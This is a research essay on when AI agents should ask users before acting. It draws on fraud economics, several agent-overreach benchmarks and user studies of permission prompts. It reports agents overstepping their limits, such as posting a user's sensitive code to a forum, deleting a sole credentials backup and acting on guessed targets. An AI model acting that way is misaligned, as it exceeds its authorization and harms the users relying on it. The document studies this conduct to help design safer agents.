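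Horvitz includes no separate term for a mistaken answer. LookOut hardly needed one, because a mistaken yes produced a draft appointment that the user could correct or close before saving. With a shopping agent, the same mistake can start a monthly charge. When *L* is large, *m* affects the upper cut-off more than anything else in the formula, so an agent that handles money must include it.

### A wish instead of an identity

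The formulas for agents closely resemble those for fraud, but whether the banks' methods also work for agents depends partly on what each check tests. A one-time code tests whether the payer is the cardholder, which was already true or false before the bank asked. The question about the subscription tests whether the user wants it, and the user may never have thought about subscriptions before June.

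If the user has no settled wish, *p* is most usefully defined as the probability that they would object after reading and understanding who the seller is, what the price is and that the charge recurs. The cut-offs still hold under this definition because they depend only on whether the user would object, not on when the objection formed.

A familiar device in its usual location makes it more likely that the payer is the cardholder, but it is not evidence that the cardholder wants ink every month. A bank's record of passed and failed challenges is also no guide to *m*, because an impostor without the customer's phone usually cannot produce the code, whereas any user can say yes to any question. A developer has to measure *m* by observing how people answer agents.

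### When the real customer approves the fraud

In authorized push payment (APP) fraud, a swindler tricks account holders into sending the money themselves, for example to buy goods that do not exist. This is the type of payment fraud closest to an agent's problem, because the customer is genuine, passes every identity check, and wants to pay at that moment. The customer would object only on learning who is receiving the money.

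In the UK, this type of fraud is growing while other fraud is shrinking slightly. The Paypers' *UK Finance* (2026) gives figures for the first half of 2026 from UK Finance, the association of British banks. APP losses rose 22% from a year earlier to £316 million, and cases rose 25% to 138,345. Losses from unauthorized fraud, in which the customer does not approve the payment, fell 2% to £343.5 million. UK Finance attributes this to better authentication and fraud detection, which push criminals towards people they can persuade to pay.

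Purchase scams made up 69% of APP cases and £66 million of the losses, an average of roughly £690 a case. They are also the most similar to the June listing, since both involve an unfamiliar seller offering something the buyer needs.

These figures are not enough to calculate *m*. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) counts a case only if someone lost money, so it leaves out customers who heeded a warning and stopped. To calculate *m*, a bank would have to record how many customers saw a warning about a payment that really was fraudulent, and how many of them paid anyway.

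APP fraud reveals a weakness in the model, which treats *p* and *m* as separate numbers even though a dishonest seller raises both. Suppose the agent puts *p* at 8% because the seller's page is vague about cancellation. If *m* is 0.4, the upper cut-off is 10.6% and the agent should ask. But the same vague page may also mislead the user, particularly if the agent copies the seller's description into its question. If that raises *m* to 0.8, the upper cut-off falls to 5.6% and the agent should refuse. Comparing the three costs still works if the agent uses the *m* for actions of this kind rather than an average over everything users approve.

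A case from April 2025 in the UK Finance report shows a way around the problem. Two customers had paid a roofing company £16,000 for guttering and returned to their bank branch because the company wanted another £15,000. The roofers had followed them in a van and were waiting outside. A member of staff alerted the police, who arrested the two people in the van. The customers might well have said yes if asked whether they wished to pay, but the staff had evidence that did not depend on their answer. An agent could get such evidence by looking up the seller somewhere other than the seller's own page before deciding whether to ask.

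British law also makes banks liable for some payments that their customers approved. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse fraud victims up to £85,000 unless the customer was grossly negligent (LBC, *APP fraud losses have fallen by an estimated £73m per year*, 2026). According to UK Finance, 88% of the losses covered by the rules were reimbursed in their first year. The bank therefore has to include most of *L* in its own calculation, which moves the cut-offs that suit it closer to those that suit its customers. If users bear all the losses from whatever they approve, an agent's developer has less reason to make it refuse and more reason to make it ask.

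### Losses without a price

Fraud losses can be counted in money, but it is harder to put an amount on the harm an agent does by sending a tactless email or deleting the only copy of a photograph. Fraud also does harm that is hard to price, however. UK Finance lists damage to victims' mental health and trust, and Khadka and Das concede that even a bank may find its costs hard to estimate. They suggest assigning a price to each piece of personal data that a challenge exposes, but this leaves open how to set the price.

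As in Elkan's rule, only the ratios of the costs matter, so the user has to make just two comparisons. The first is how many times worse an unwanted action is than a missed one (20 in the ink example). The second is how many needless questions the user would answer to avoid one unwanted action (400). Someone who cannot value a photograph in euros may still be able to say that losing it would be worse than answering a thousand needless questions.

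When even the ratios are uncertain, the agent can check whether its decision depends on them. Suppose *L* could be anything from €50 to €1,000. With *m* = 0.1, asking costs least throughout that range if *p* is between 1.1% and 8.6%, so the agent can ask without settling the value of *L*. With *m* = 0.4, this holds only if *p* is between 1.7% and 2.3%. When answers are more reliable, the agent can therefore decide with a rougher estimate of how bad an unwanted action would be.

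Losses to other people are a harder case. If the agent sends a colleague's medical details to a client, the colleague suffers most of the harm. The user can approve the email but cannot consent on the colleague's behalf. Part of *L* therefore remains even when the user approves after careful thought, which has the same effect in the formula as a higher *m*.

### Learning from few complaints

When a customer reports a payment as fraudulent, the bank gains a labelled example it can use to correct its fraud estimates. An AI agent gets far fewer such examples. Some users will not notice an unwanted subscription, and others will cancel it without telling the agent. When the agent refuses to buy something, it usually never finds out whether the user would have been pleased with it.

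LookOut could gather labels more easily because they came from the user's ordinary work. If the user opened the calendar soon after reading a message, the program stored that message as relevant to scheduling. A shopping agent can collect some labels in the same way, from purchases the user returns and from answers to its questions. But the answers contain the errors that *m* measures, and they cover only the middle range in which the agent asks.

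Banks' labels are also imperfect. LBC cites UK Finance's estimate that romance scam victims make an average of about ten payments before they realize what is happening. The delay can make it unclear whether fraud is rising. UK Finance dates each fraud by when the bank closed the claim, and on that basis APP losses rose 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million. The Payment Systems Regulator says losses are down, based on a review Frontier Economics did for it that dated fraud by when it happened.

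A bank at least knows roughly how common fraud is. According to Open Banking, a UK organisation that monitors fraud in payments made through its system, about one in 2,500 payments across the industry was fraudulent in 2025. The bank can therefore start from a probability of 0.04% before it looks at a payment. If the possible loss is €200, the expected cost of letting the payment through is 8 cents, much less than the cost of asking. An agent rarely has a comparable figure for how often users object to, say, a switch from single purchases to a subscription.

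One user's history cannot supply a precise enough estimate of how often that user would object. With *m* = 0.4, the lower cut-off is 0.42%, or one objection in 240 actions. After 12 purchases without a complaint, the true objection rate could still be as high as 22% at the usual 95% confidence level. The agent would need about 720 such purchases to show, at the same confidence level, that the rate is below 0.42%. A developer can reach such numbers by pooling many users, but the result is then an average over people who may want different things.

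Chow proved that if a system follows his rule, its error rate can be calculated from how often it rejects patterns at each threshold, without anyone having to identify the errors. The same reasoning suggests that a developer could add up an agent's own estimates of *p* for the actions it took without asking to get the expected number of unwanted ones.

If the agent puts *p* at 0.2% for actions that users object to 2% of the time, the total will be ten times too low, and nothing in the calculation will reveal the mistake. In a follow-up study in the same volume, Keinosuke Fukunaga and David Kessell found that the method also understated the true error rate when they had to estimate the properties of the classes from samples. Someone still has to check a sample of the agent's actions with the users concerned.

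### Ranking actions when the probability is unknown

An agent that cannot estimate *p* may still be able to tell which of two actions is riskier. *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty* formalizes this for classifiers that can abstain. The best policy is to abstain when the expected loss exceeds a threshold, but the probabilities needed to calculate that loss are usually unavailable. The paper proposes learning a score that ranks cases by expected loss, and this ranking is enough to construct an optimal policy.

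An agent should order its questions by the loss each would prevent, (1 − *m*)*pL*, and not by *p* alone. Suppose it is considering two actions with the same *m*. Deleting a temporary file carries a 5% chance of an objection and a loss of €1, while emailing a client carries a 1% chance and a loss of €500. Before allowing for *m*, the expected losses are 5 cents and €5. The agent should ask about the email first, although the user is less likely to object to it.

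Someone then has to decide how high an action must rank before the agent asks about it. Horvitz let LookOut's users set the two thresholds without stating how bad each outcome would be, and observed that their choice implies a view of this anyway. A user could also limit the number of questions per day. If the agent takes fifty doubtful actions a day and the user is willing to read five questions, the agent asks about the five highest-ranked actions. This limit may allow too few questions on a day with many risky actions and too many on a quiet one, but the agent asks the questions that prevent the most harm.

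A ranking helps less with refusals, because the choice between asking and refusing also depends on *B*, the value of the action to a user who wants it. But it can still keep an agent consistent. If the agent refuses a subscription from one seller, it should also refuse one from the same seller that costs more, is harder to cancel and is no more useful.

Rankings can be wrong too, and the mistakes may differ between kinds of action. An agent might judge payments well but consistently underestimate how much people mind losing files. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* addresses this problem in Chow's setting. His single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors. Separate thresholds for each class did better in a test on remote-sensing images from several sensors. An agent could similarly use separate thresholds for payments,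 deletions and messages, and adjust each one as complaints about that kind of action come in.

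## Whether models recognize when they should ask

An agent without a record of past complaints has to estimate *p* and *L* from the situation. Pochampally's test scenarios vary four features relevant to these estimates.

- Scope, meaning whether the user asked for this action, mainly affects *p*. In the Project Sync example, a user who asked for the move is unlikely to object to it, while one who only asked about conflicts may well object.
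- Stakes, meaning how costly a mistake would be, affect *L*. Deleting the wrong cache file costs almost nothing, but deleting thesis_final.docx could cost months of work.
- Reversibility also affects *L*. Suppose the user wants generated files cleared out of the Downloads folder. If the agent moves a thumbnail to the Trash, the user can restore it for 30 days. If the agent deletes it permanently, the user has to make it again or do without it.
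- Visibility, meaning whether other people will see the result, affects *L* and who bears it. An agent that puts a mistaken meeting summary in the user's private notes leaves time to correct it. If it posts the same summary to the whole team, colleagues may act on it first.

A change in one of these features should not always change the decision. If restoring the thumbnail takes less effort than answering a question, *L* is smaller than *k*, and asking is worse than proceeding no matter how likely the user is to object. If a loss already justifies a question, a larger loss may justify the same question.

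### How DelegationBench tests a model's judgment

DelegationBench has 156 short scenarios about files, calendars, messages, purchases, publishing and code. Each gives an instruction, some context and one proposed tool call. The core of the benchmark is 48 matched pairs of scenarios, 12 for each of the four features. The two scenarios in a pair are meant to differ only in that feature. Ten models from five families judged every scenario five times, choosing one of the four responses each time, which made 7,800 judgments.

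Three computer-science students labelled the same scenarios without seeing the models' answers. They agreed unanimously on 79 scenarios, split two to one on 70, and gave three different answers on the other seven. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce, was 0.54 for whether the agent should proceed at all and 0.44 for the choice among the four responses. Because this agreement is only moderate, Pochampally uses the majority label as a point of comparison and does not treat it as the correct answer.

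The models matched the majority label in 50.6% to 73.4% of cases. Always proceeding would have scored 46.3%, and always asking for permission 47.7%.

Pochampally then wrote a three-line keyword rule. Under it, an agent asks for information if the text contains one of 15 phrases that suggest a missing fact, asks for permission if one of 14 risky words appears outside the instruction, and otherwise proceeds. The rule matched the annotators 69.1% of the time, more often than eight of the ten models. But its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 matched pairs (19%), while the models' rates of proceeding moved in the expected direction in 46% to 71% of them. Because Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios, its score doesn't show how well keywords would work elsewhere. It does show that an agent can agree with people fairly often while ignoring most of the features that the pairs vary.

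A model that doesn't react to a feature may still be right. In the stakes pairs, the annotators mostly wanted the agent to stop even when little was at stake. A majority favored proceeding in 10% of the low-stakes versions and in none of the high-stakes ones. An agent that asked in both versions would match them and still count as unresponsive. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the highest agreement of any model, and its rate of proceeding did not change in any of the 12 stakes pairs. It may have overlooked the stakes or stopped in both versions as the annotators preferred.

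The models also responded to the consequences of an action, not only to alarming words. In a separate set of scenarios, Pochampally combined risky or mild wording with serious or trivial consequences, such as "permanently delete" or "remove" applied to a thesis or a cache file. In all six groups of scenarios, the consequences changed the models' average rate of proceeding at least as much as the wording did. For file deletion, consequences changed the rate by 28 percentage points and wording by 2. For code changes, consequences changed it by 94 points and wording by 6. For sending email, each changed it by 1 point.

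In 12 scenarios that omitted something the agent needed, such as which of two identically named files to move, every model asked for the missing information in every trial. A majority of annotators did so in only eight of the 12.

### Actions that nobody requested

Scope had by far the largest effect on the models. When the instruction no longer requested the action, each model's rate of proceeding fell by 78 to 100 percentage points. Among annotators, the share of votes for proceeding fell only from 81% to 53%, and a majority still favored proceeding in 8 of the 12 cases where the action wasn't requested. In the Project Sync pair, no model moved the meeting when the user had asked only for a review, although most annotators would have let the agent move it.

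The models therefore treated an unrequested action as almost forbidden, while the annotators considered what the user was likely to want. Someone who asks about calendar conflicts presumably wants them resolved, so *p* may be fairly low even if they didn't ask to move anything. Still, the annotators may have been too permissive because it was not their meeting. They also differed in how much the request mattered, as removing it lowered one annotator's rate of proceeding by 8 points and another's by 58.

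The other features had smaller effects. Making an action irreversible lowered the models' rates of proceeding by 17 to 63 points, and raising the stakes lowered them by 0 to 65 points. Visibility changed them by at most 17 points. In every visibility scenario, most annotators would have proceeded whether or not other people would see the result, so by their standard a model was usually right to ignore visibility. These scenarios therefore can't be used to tell whether a model would notice an audience when it mattered.

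These effects are also uncertain for any one model. A review found that 13 of the 24 stakes and reversibility pairs also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. Excluding those pairs lowered the measured effect of stakes from 42 points to 12 for GPT-5.6 Sol and raised it from 65 to 100 for Claude Opus 4.8. The 12 pairs for each feature came from only three basic situations.

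### The same question in different forms

Pochampally put 48 of the scenarios to the models in five forms: the original menu of four responses, the same menu in varying order, a shorter version, a version worded as a policy, and an open question without a menu. Changing the form shifted how often models proceeded by up to 4.2 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and up to 52.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B.

How likely a user is to object does not depend on how a developer words the prompt. A model whose decisions shift by 50 points when the wording changes cannot be estimating *p* consistently. The problem is much smaller for some models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, whose decisions shifted by at most 8.3 points.

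Varying the order of the four options is an easy partial remedy. It brought every model's answers closer to the annotators' votes, though only barely for Gemini 3.6 Flash. It often made models less likely to proceed when the annotators would have stopped, but it also led to more unnecessary stops.

### Judging an action and carrying it out

To test behaviour, Pochampally turned the same 48 scenarios into tasks. The agent received the instruction, 15 simulated tools and up to three turns, but no proposed action. It could ask the user a question at any point. Every model asked less often in this setting than when it judged a proposed action (last two columns of the table). The first two columns compare the models' judgments with the annotators' majority label.

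| Model | Proceeded where annotators would stop | Stopped where annotators would proceed | Asked when judging | Asked when acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2% | 29.0% | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 25.3% | 23.5% | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.5% | 20.0% | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 38.5% | 26.7% | 23.4% | 5.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.3% | 20.9% | 23.3% | 16.3% |
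| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.5% | 22.3% | 24.6% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 43.8% | 22.0% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 19.4% | 19.2% | 15.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.3% | 23.5% | 15.8% | 4.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.8% | 25.8% | 10.0% | 0.4% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked more often than any other model when judging, but less often than all but one when acting. A developer who picked it for its cautious judgments would have got an agent that hardly ever asked. Of all the models, Claude Sonnet 5 asked most often when acting, in a fifth of its runs.

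The experiment does not explain the drop. When judging, a model sees a finished proposal and a menu that includes asking for permission. When acting, it has to come up with the action itself, answer in a different format, and think of asking for permission without seeing it listed as an option. Any of these differences might be responsible. A model may never think to evaluate a step it devised itself, but testing this would require changing one difference at a time.

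Each model was still more likely to use the relevant tool in scenarios where it had more often judged that it should proceed, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.75. However, the models that most often judged that they should proceed were not the ones that used the tool most often when acting.

### Decisions under a written rule

Models do much better when a written policy determines whether they should ask. One of Pochampally's policies lets the agent reschedule a meeting if every attendee is an employee, unless the meeting is in a protected time slot. The agent must work out from the facts whether it may act or must ask. Three models scored between 97.3% and 100% on 96 cases of this kind, where the score is the average of a model's accuracy on permitted actions and its accuracy on actions that needed approval. All six errors were unnecessary questions. The same models made no mistakes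 at 17 decision points from simulated retail tasks, where the policy requires the customer's confirmation before the agent cancels an order or changes an address.

In a separate experiment with standing policies, models from five families acted without the required approval in only 2 of 600 cases.

With such a rule, the model only has to check whether the facts fit the rule, instead of estimating *p*. If the user had added "ask before buying anything that charges the card more than once" in January, the model could have made the June decision just by checking the listing. The test cases stated all the relevant facts, but real pages often don't. The monthly charge may appear only in a listing's terms and conditions. A rule also can't cover cases that its author didn't think of.

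### Overreach in longer tasks

DelegationBench's scenarios are short and synthetic. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions, and builds 286 tasks from them in a simulated environment. Each task specifies in advance what counts as finishing it and which actions the user has not authorized. In one task, the user wants to know why some code fails to compile and tells the agent to consult a forum. One agent reported the correct fix, which would pass a test of task completion alone, but it had first used the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

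Four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort, ran every task in three agent frameworks (the software that connects a model to its tools). In 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, the agent did something the user had not authorized. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort level and framework. Extra reasoning barely changed the overall rate, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.

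Zhang and colleagues infer too much when they say that a user who delegates five tasks can expect overreach in one of them. They built their test tasks around situations in which agents had already gone too far, and everyday tasks may prompt overreach less often. The scoring could also miss some overreach, since it counts only the actions listed in advance.

The lowest rate was 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol in one framework. In DelegationBench, the same model judged that it should proceed in more than half of the cases where the annotators would have stopped. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tasks and standards differ, but a reader could not have predicted either result from the other.

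The agents took little account of harm. In 91 pairs of tasks, the unauthorized action directly damaged safety or privacy in one version but not the other. Agents took the action in 17.9% of runs of the harmful version and 20.8% of runs of the other, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Agents that weighed *L* should have held back more often in the harmful version. They were also more likely to overreach under the ordinary pressures of a task (23.5%) than when an attacker had planted instructions (17.6%), so a defence against prompt injection would leave much of the problem unsolved.

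Agents asked the user something before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They overreached in 14.0% of those runs and 21.6% of the rest, and the association held after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, framework, reasoning effort and type of task. The questions themselves may not have prevented the overreach, because agents may ask more readily when the limits of a task are easy to see. The simulated user was also instructed to reject every unauthorized proposal, which amounts to setting *m* at zero, so questions to real users would probably prevent less overreach.

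### Programming agents that clean up too much

Programming agents can do lasting damage with a single command. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to tidy up a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old backup with the only copy of a live system's passwords. Three of the four agents in the test deleted the backup.

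The full benchmark has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. Qu and colleagues kept only scenarios in which a scripted careless agent triggered more violations than a scripted cautious one, so that each scenario could be used to distinguish careful agents from careless ones. They then tested four agent products with six models.

A preliminary experiment compared, in 76 of its scenarios, prompts that stated what the agent was allowed to do with otherwise identical prompts that did not. Removing this statement raised the rate of overreach in Claude Code from 0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. This fits Pochampally's finding that models follow explicit rules well. But the effect may be much smaller in general. For GLM-4.6, it shrank to 2.6 percentage points in the full benchmark, where the scenarios also varied in other ways, such as the number of distracting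 files.

The framework made a larger difference than the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, which Qu and colleagues describe as asking before it continues. Whether the user gets a question therefore depends on more than the model's judgment. However, OpenHands is not always safer. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the average rates for OpenHands and two other frameworks differed by less than two points.

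Qu and colleagues' rates may be somewhat too high. A person rechecked 50 runs and found that about a quarter of those the automatic scoring had flagged were acceptable. *SNARE* (2026), a follow-up that generates scenarios to provoke the same behaviour, reports a rate of 19.5% across four agents and five models. Because it searches for such scenarios, this rate does not show how often agents overreach in ordinary work either.

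### Guessing which object the user meant

Sometimes a user clearly requests an action but doesn't say what to apply it to. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 69 tasks in software operations, such as deleting an old branch of a code repository or silencing an alert. Each task had 32 different wordings, making 2,208 prompts. The wordings varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to a shared or live system. The environment and the correct action stayed the same. The agents worked without a confirmation step, and a program compared the system's state before and after each run.

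The agents acted in 70.9% of runs when the prompt named the target exactly, and still acted in 59.5% when it used a phrase that fitted several objects, such as "the old one". When they acted, they hit a wrong target 9.6% of the time with exact names and 75.1% of the time with ambiguous phrases. In the ink example, a question costs €0.50 and the user approves four in ten unwanted actions. With those values and a 75.1% chance of error, guessing is cheaper than asking only if hitting the wrong target costs less than about €1.11, and deleting the wrong branch could easily cost more.

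This contrasts strikingly with DelegationBench, where every model asked for the missing fact every time. Ji and colleagues used different and mostly smaller models, so the comparison is not exact. But in DelegationBench the model saw a proposed call with an empty field. An agent working by itself can fill the field with whatever it finds in the folder and may never notice that anything was missing.

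The agents acted about as often when a mistake would reach a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). Only the prompt indicated the greater danger. The environment did not change, so an agent that inspected it might have discounted the warning. Ji and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that danger does not give the agent an obvious question to ask, whereas an agent that finds three candidate branches can easily ask which one the user means.

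Across the five combinations of agent and model, between 27.0% and 46.3% of all runs hit a wrong target or did more than necessary. Among runs in which the agent acted, the range was 55.8% to 67.8%. Agents exceeded the necessary scope in 14% to 38% of runs when the task concerned a single object, such as an issue or a build file. For tasks on shared systems, the figures were 60% for deployment and traffic control and 77% for infrastructure and monitoring, because a change there can affect much more than the object the user named.

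### From judgments to probabilities

The cut-offs require calibrated probabilities, and these experiments don't test calibration directly. In DelegationBench the models chose a response without stating how likely an objection was, and the studies of longer tasks recorded only what the agents did. A developer can't use the share of repeated trials in which a model stops as an estimate of *p*, the probability of an objection, because that share may also depend on *L*. A model may stop because an objection is likely, or because the loss would be large even though an objection is unlikely.

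The repeated trials are also a poor measure of how unsure a model is. Five trials can only give estimates in multiples of 20%, which is too coarse for the ink agent's lower cut-off of 0.42%. More trials would not help if the model gives the same answer every time, whether or not the case is difficult. In Pochampally's study, the models gave five identical answers in 81% of cases where the annotators split two to one, and in 78% where the annotators were unanimous.

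The models' judgments are more useful as a ranking. When a scenario in which the annotators would proceed is paired with one in which they would stop, the model's rate of proceeding is higher for the first in 60% to 80% of pairs, depending on the model and counting ties as half. Guessing would achieve 50%. The ranking can help decide which actions to ask about first, but it would still put many pairs in the wrong order.

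Researchers need better data on users as well as better measurements of the models. Three annotators can give a scenario only 0, 1, 2 or 3 votes, which is too coarse to distinguish a 1% chance of an objection from a 10% chance. The annotators also judged what an agent should do in someone else's situation, which is different from objecting to something that has happened to their own files.

A developer could convert a model's judgments into probabilities by comparing them with the objections that users actually make, as banks do with fraud scores. The comparison would have to use the agent's actual prompt and tools, because judgments change with the wording and don't carry over reliably to action. The developer would also have to repeat it whenever the model changes. Without such data, the model's own judgment cannot provide an estimate of *p* that is nearly precise enough for the cut-offs.

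Asking the model narrower questions is more realistic. It can usually tell whether the user requested an action and whether a written rule covers it. The program around the model can check some other facts without any judgment, such as whether a deletion goes to the Trash or a command reaches a live system. For the June subscription, the model would only have to recognize that the charge recurs and that the user never asked for a recurring one. Users themselves would have to provide the estimate of how often they object to such a change.

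## What a user's answer is worth

Asking helps only if users answer differently about the actions they want and the ones they don't. Suppose there is a 2% chance that an action is unwanted, and the user approves 95% of wanted actions and 40% of unwanted ones. A yes lowers the chance that the action is unwanted to about 0.9%. A no raises it to about 20%, so about four in five of this user's refusals stop an action that the user wanted. If the user approved 95% of both kinds, the chance would stay at 2% whatever the answer, and the question would only have taken time.

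In general, with *m* and *n* again standing for mistaken approvals and mistaken refusals,

odds of an objection after a yes = odds before × *m* / (1 − *n*).

The value of a yes therefore depends on the ratio of the two approval rates, (1 − *n*)/*m*. In the example this is 0.95/0.4, so a yes cuts the odds of an objection by a factor of 2.4.

### What a 93% acceptance rate shows

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the permission prompts that Claude Code shows them. It cites this figure in a discussion of approval fatigue. Even careful users would accept most prompts if most of the proposed actions were fine, so the figure doesn't prove that people click without looking.

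A 93% acceptance rate is compatible with any value of *m* from 0 to 1. If users never reject an action they want, the 7% of prompts they reject all concern unwanted actions. In that case, 7% of the proposed actions were unwanted if users catch every unwanted one, and 14% were if they catch half. But acceptance could also be 93% if only 1% of the proposed actions were unwanted and users approved all of them. The rejections would then all be of wanted actions, perhaps because users misread some commands.

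Anthropic seems to regard nearly all ordinary actions as harmless, since it used 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees to measure how often an automatic reviewer would block harmless actions. An acceptance rate that rose as users saw more prompts, while the proposed actions stayed the same, would be better evidence of fatigue. To measure *m*, however, a researcher has to include actions that users didn't ask for and count how many of them users approve.

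### A simulated day with seven unrequested actions

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied how 113 people in the United States, none of whom worked in the software industry, answered an AI assistant's permission prompts. In August 2026, each person spent about eleven minutes supervising the assistant through a scripted day of emails, a trip to the airport and some tidying up afterwards. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, and seven were overreach, such as reading the user's private messages. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved, and did not recommend an answer.

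The participants used one of three permission designs:

- In the first, 34 participants approved or denied every action.
- In the second, 44 participants decided only on the actions that a model had passed on to them. The model had judged each action before the study. It allowed eight and passed on ten, including all seven cases of overreach.
- In the third, 35 participants wrote their own rules before the day began. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions outside these categories ran without a prompt.

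The participants who decided on every action approved 94.1% of the necessary actions and 40.3% of the overreach, so their approval lowered the odds that an action was overreach by a factor of about 2.3. They took roughly eight seconds per decision. The table gives the share of prompts that participants approved for each unrequested action.

| Unrequested action | Deciding on every action | Model review | Own rules |
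|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
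| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Most participants put off decisions that they could have settled by writing rules in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, and 16 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories. The "ask" rules led to prompts for 199 unrequested actions, and participants approved 133 of them. Another 15 unrequested actions ran automatically under "allow" rules.

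As a result, this design blocked only about 40% of the overreach, compared with 59.6% when participants decided on every action and 53.9% with model review. After Yan's statistical adjustment, the gaps were 20.1 and 14.5 percentage points, and only the larger remained reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced prompts from 18 to 10.9 per person, but writing them took up most of the time saved. Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, so an interface can make people feel in control without protecting them better.

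### Why the rule-writers asked, and then agreed

Many of the "ask" rules probably arose because the categories were broad. Before the simulated day, participants had answered two questions about each category. For spending, one question was about a small fee needed to complete a task, and the other was about an optional extra that nobody had requested. In 66 of the 140 cases, the participant answered the two questions differently, so neither "allow" nor "never" would have matched both answers. Of those 66 cases, 53 became "ask" rules.

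Breadth is only part of the explanation. Both actions that involved private information were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without hindering the assigned tasks. Only 10 participants chose it, while 23 chose "ask". They couldn't know in advance which actions the rule would cover, and they had some reason to be cautious about "never", since such rules blocked 11 necessary actions in the other categories.

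It is harder to explain why the rule-writers approved so much more when prompted. The comparison is uneven because they saw a prompt only if they had chosen "ask". People with firm objections may have chosen "never", leaving the more willing ones to answer. But even if every action blocked by a "never" rule counts as a denial and every action allowed by an "allow" rule counts as an approval, the rule-writers still let through 148 of 245 unrequested actions, or 60.4%. That is well above the rates in the other two groups, so selection can't account for the whole difference. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the study did not test this.

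Late recruitment doesn't seem to explain the gap either. Yan first assigned participants to the three designs at random, then recruited more people for the rule-writing group alone to bring it closer in size to the others. Among the 94 randomly assigned participants, the gap in blocked overreach between the rule-writers and those who decided on every action was slightly larger, at 25.0 points. But only 16 of these participants wrote rules, and the gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 40 points. The study also has a single author, and nobody has repeated it yet.

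### How much of the approval was a mistake

Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned task did not call for it, whereas *m* concerns actions the participant would object to. Nearly everyone approved the call to the airport, and most of them may have thought it was a good idea. Without that action, the approval rate among people who decided on every action falls from 40.3% to 32.4%.

The rates in the table are therefore upper bounds on *m* for these participants, as long as people approve wanted actions at least as often as unwanted ones. If participants wanted a quarter of the unrequested actions and approved all of those, *m* would be about 20% among people who decided on every action. If they wanted everything they approved, *m* would be zero. At an *m* of 66.8%, the ink agent should refuse the subscription once the chance of an objection passes 6.6%, but at an *m* of 20%, it could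 keep asking until that chance reaches 19%.

Participants' answers before the simulated day narrow this down a little. Under the "ask" rules, participants decided on 56 unrequested actions after having answered "never" to a similar example, and they approved 24 (43%). Some may have had good reasons to change their minds when they saw the actual case, such as the insurance costing only $12. At the end, Yan asked whether each executed action was fine or "Not what I wanted", but the paper does not report the answers, which would have been the most direct evidence of mistaken approvals.

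These bounds hold only for the experiment. No real money or messages were at risk, which may have made people more permissive than they would be at home. But more than a third of the proposed actions were overreach, and the instructions asked people to answer carefully, so a user who has seen hundreds of harmless prompts in a row might well approve more unwanted actions than these participants did.

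### Attention over months of prompts

Security researchers encountered this problem long before AI agents. Studies of browser warnings found that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it, an effect called habituation. Research on early Android phones found that few users read or understood the screens that listed an app's permissions. In a 2015 field study of Android, Primal Wijesekera and colleagues showed that people judge the same kind of access differently depending on the context, so one answer at installation could not express what they wanted later. Asking each time lets users consider the context, but the repetition makes them pay less attention.

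Some attackers exploit this weariness. After stealing a password, they trigger login prompts until the account's owner approves one. Even a careful owner is at risk. If the chance of a mistaken yes is 5% per prompt and the prompts are independent, the owner will approve at least one of twenty prompts about 64% of the time. An agent that keeps proposing an action the user has turned down has the same effect without any ill intent. If *m* is 0.4, three requests for the same unwanted action would get at least one yes 78% of the time.

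Salerno and colleagues surveyed and interviewed software practitioners. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee was concerned about permissions at first but "stopped caring" once the requests began to look alike. Another described reading nothing when they had three hours to deliver something. These are self-reports from volunteers, who probably overstate their care. In answer to a separate question, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, compared with the 47.7% who said they read requests carefully.

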